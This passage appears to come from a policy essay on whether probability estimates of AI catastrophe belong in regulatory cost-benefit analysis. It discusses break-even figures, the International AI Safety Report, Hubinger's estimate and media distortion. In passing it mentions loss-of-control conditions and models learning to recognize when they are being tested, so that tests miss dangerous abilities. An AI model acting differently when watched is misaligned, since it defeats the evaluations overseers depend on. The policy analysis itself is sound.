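An order-of-magnitude estimate of the probability of catastrophe is often enough for regulators. A comment posted with Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, argues that extinction risks of 2 and 17 percent call for much the same policy. This is true of the testing rule, because both figures are well above its break-even probability of about 0.8 percent over 30 years. If the rule cost $5 billion a year instead of $500 million, the break-even probability would be about 8 percent, and only the 17 percent estimate would justify the rule. Researchers need more precision only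 when the break-even probability falls within their range of estimates.

*Conditional estimates* break the question into parts that people can study. Parry and colleagues' respondents, for example, said how far particular trial results would raise their estimate of epidemic risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats expert disagreement about losing control of AI as a reason to develop better methods, and suggests trying to quantify how likely each promising control strategy is to succeed. Those estimates would be more useful in an impact assessment than another probability of catastrophe, because each comes close to an effect size.

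A researcher can also publish a whole probability distribution. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of 1.6 percent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that "means are misleading" when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. He prefers a diagram showing that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent. An agency would still need the mean.

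A journalist can still reduce any of these formats to a headline number by multiplying the conditional estimates or quoting the top of the range. But others can then check the steps behind that number, which they cannot do when a researcher supplies only the final probability.

Some researchers rely on severity instead of giving probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if its consequences are bad enough, and notes that opinions on the probability of losing control vary. That argument may justify research, but it gives an agency no way to tell a worthwhile rule from a wasteful one. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that almost any cost looks acceptable when weighed against extinction, even though an outcome's severity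 is little evidence of its probability.

### What the International AI Safety Report does

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, is the closest thing to an official international position. It summarizes the evidence and makes no policy recommendations.

The report gives numbers for some forecasts of AI progress. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20 percent that, within the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median among superforecasters was 8 percent. Forecasters raised their estimate to 18 percent when they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. The report also presents four OECD scenarios for the state of AI in 2030, ranging from a standstill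 to rapid acceleration. It treats all four as plausible and does not rank them.

Bengio and colleagues describe the likelihood of loss of control only in words. They write that expert opinion varies greatly, with some experts finding the scenarios implausible and others finding them likely enough to deserve attention because so much is at stake. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), divided the second group into experts who expected loss of control to happen and those who saw a modest chance of it. Policymakers reading the 2026 wording can no longer tell whether any experts consider loss of control more likely than not. Even rough probability bands, such as "below 1 percent" and "above 10 percent", would have shown this disagreement.

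However, there are good reasons for caution. The project needs contributors who disagree to accept a common text. Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned of extinction, were senior advisers, and Kapoor was one of the writers. A consensus figure would also have carried far more authority than one person's post, even though the method behind it would have been no better.

The report is more useful to an agency for its account of what would have to go wrong. An AI system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. An agency can ask experts about each condition separately. Bengio and colleagues also found that models had become better at recognizing when they were being tested, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. This is direct evidence about the testing rule, because a test that a model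 can recognize will probably prevent less harm. The report lists better uncertainty estimates among the things researchers still need to develop.

### What an agency could do with Hubinger's statement

Suppose an agency took Hubinger's figure at its lower limit of 10 percent and spread it evenly over ten years. The yearly probability would be about 1 percent, or 1 in 95. Even if the agency counted only the $18 trillion loss from a million deaths, the testing rule would break even by removing less than 0.3 percent of the risk. That looks like an easy case for the rule, but it depends on information that Hubinger did not provide:

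| What the agency needs | What Hubinger supplied |
|---|---|
| Event | The death of all humans, with no account of how it would happen |
| Timing | Within a decade, with low risk from current models |
| Baseline | No statement of the laws and safeguards he assumed |
| Effect size | None |
| Range | More than 10%, with no upper limit |
| Basis | Personal opinion of an employee at a company the rule would cover |

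The most serious gap is the lack of an estimate of how much the rule would reduce the risk. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making it behave as people intend. If nobody knows how to do that, developers might pass every required test and still build something they could not control. The rule would then remove almost none of the risk, so it would have almost no benefit even if the probability of catastrophe were high.

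Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger later described the danger from existing models as low. If he is right, spreading the 10 percent evenly over the decade would overstate the risk in the early years.

GDN Online notes that Hubinger did not explain how AI would kill everyone, so an agency could not judge which safeguards would interrupt the process. By contrast, Homeland Security Newswire describes how physicists working on the atomic bomb in 1942 feared that an explosion might set off a nuclear reaction throughout the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction could not produce heat faster than the atmosphere lost it. They could settle the question because someone had proposed a specific mechanism and physicists knew the relevant laws. AI researchers can often describe a mechanism, but they have no equivalent laws for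 calculating the outcome.

An agency could still use the statement as a lead. Officials could ask Hubinger for his reasoning, what results would change his mind, and what his estimate would be with and without specific safeguards. They could put the same questions to specialists at other companies and to skeptics. But the agency could not base a rule on the post itself, because outsiders cannot reproduce the figure.

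When CBS News asked about Coxon's claims, a British government spokesperson said Britain would keep testing advanced models and base its policy decisions on evidence. The spokesperson neither accepted nor rejected any probability.

### The evidence on three disputed points

**Whether calibration carries over to unprecedented events.** An anonymous researcher interviewed for AI Impacts' *Summary of an interview on the strength of the evidence* conceded that the evidence for AI risk is weaker than governments usually want before adopting expensive policies, but cited a record of good calibration as one reason to believe in the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor counter that nobody could tell from a forecaster's record whether they habitually exaggerate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1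 percent. By their calculation, showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common scoring rule.

Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. A test of only rare events would work much faster. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. If the forecaster were right, about three of the events should happen, and the chance of seeing none would be only 5 percent. Researchers could therefore use such a test to identify people who habitually exaggerate small risks. They still could not show that skill at forecasting other rare events extends to AI, and in the 2022 tournament, participants' short-term accuracy had almost no relationship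 to their long-term estimates.

Tetlock's project may help because its forecasts include losses from AI as small as a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which people will be able to check. But titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, doubts that deaths caused by current AI can be extrapolated to extinction. Such a trend would probably imply a very low risk, but only from current technology, and most of the concern is about future systems. On present evidence, the critics are right that no forecaster has earned special trust on this question.

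The main example of an official who may have misused such a number is Lina Khan, who called herself a techno-optimist while chairing the Federal Trade Commission because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor say that is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism. Their criticism also shows why numbers help, since nobody would have noticed the disagreement if Khan had only called the risk small.

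News coverage has also distorted these estimates. Maxwell's (2026) headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, turns Hubinger's "more than 10%" into 10 percent. L'Express' *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité* attributes the figure to Coxon. Axios writes that people inside AI companies may use 10 percent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears a level of danger that nobody would accept from an airplane.

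All of this comes from interviews and the press. None of the published assessments in the EU, the UK or California used a probability of AI catastrophe, so nobody has yet seen an agency misuse one in an assessment. An agency would have more opportunity to catch errors than an interviewer or journalist, because reviewers and commenters would examine its calculation.

Precedents are mixed on whether leaving out an estimate biases decisions. British ministers and the European Commission backed AI policies whose main benefits had not been given a monetary value, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down reactor filters despite their unquantified benefits. Decision-makers therefore do not always treat an omitted harm as zero, but these cases are too few and too different to show how much omissions change decisions on average.

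Narayanan and Kapoor's own standard gives some support to people who fear that regulators will treat researchers' silence as a probability of zero. If a policy has to be worthwhile even when the risk is negligible, its benefits other than preventing catastrophe must cover its costs. If the testing rule prevented $100 million of fraud a year, those benefits would fall $400 million short, just as if the agency had set the probability of catastrophe to zero.

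### Advising an agency and speaking in public

An agency can question an adviser, compare the answer with others and publish the reasoning. To help it do this, researchers should disclose their employer and any shares they own, and separate what they know professionally from what they only believe. Someone who studies how language models deceive people is qualified to judge whether tests will detect deception, but should leave estimates of an epidemic's death toll to epidemiologists. Advisers should also volunteer the weaknesses in their case, as the anonymous researcher at AI Impacts did, because officials may not know enough to ask. If Coxon is right that insiders are franker in private, agencies should let them answer anonymously.

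The reasoning behind a probability of catastrophe is more useful than the number. *Will AI end everything*, a 2023 talk, explains what goes into the speaker's own probability. Listeners most often said that it helped them think about the question for themselves instead of deferring to others. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject such estimates, also want forecasters to explain their process and evidence so that policymakers can decide whether the justification is good enough.

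Public advocacy aims instead to persuade people that a problem deserves attention. A short message suits that purpose, but people will repeat any number in it without its conditions. Noah Smith told Shapira that safety advocates had achieved nothing in Washington because they addressed policymakers as if they were on LessWrong, an online forum where people routinely exchange such probabilities. He is right that the audiences differ, though "nothing" is too harsh. Advocates can make their point without a number. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority and gave no probability. Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed with its content but praised its bluntness.

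Hubinger was entitled to state his view, which he labeled as personal, and the public has an interest in knowing what the people building AI believe. But an agency would be wrong to enter his estimate in a cost-benefit analysis as though it were advice prepared for that purpose. A researcher who is asked directly for a personal figure, for example at a legislative hearing, should answer honestly and explain how little supports it. Hinton did both in a BBC interview that Harford quotes, calling 10 percent "not unreasonable" and adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".
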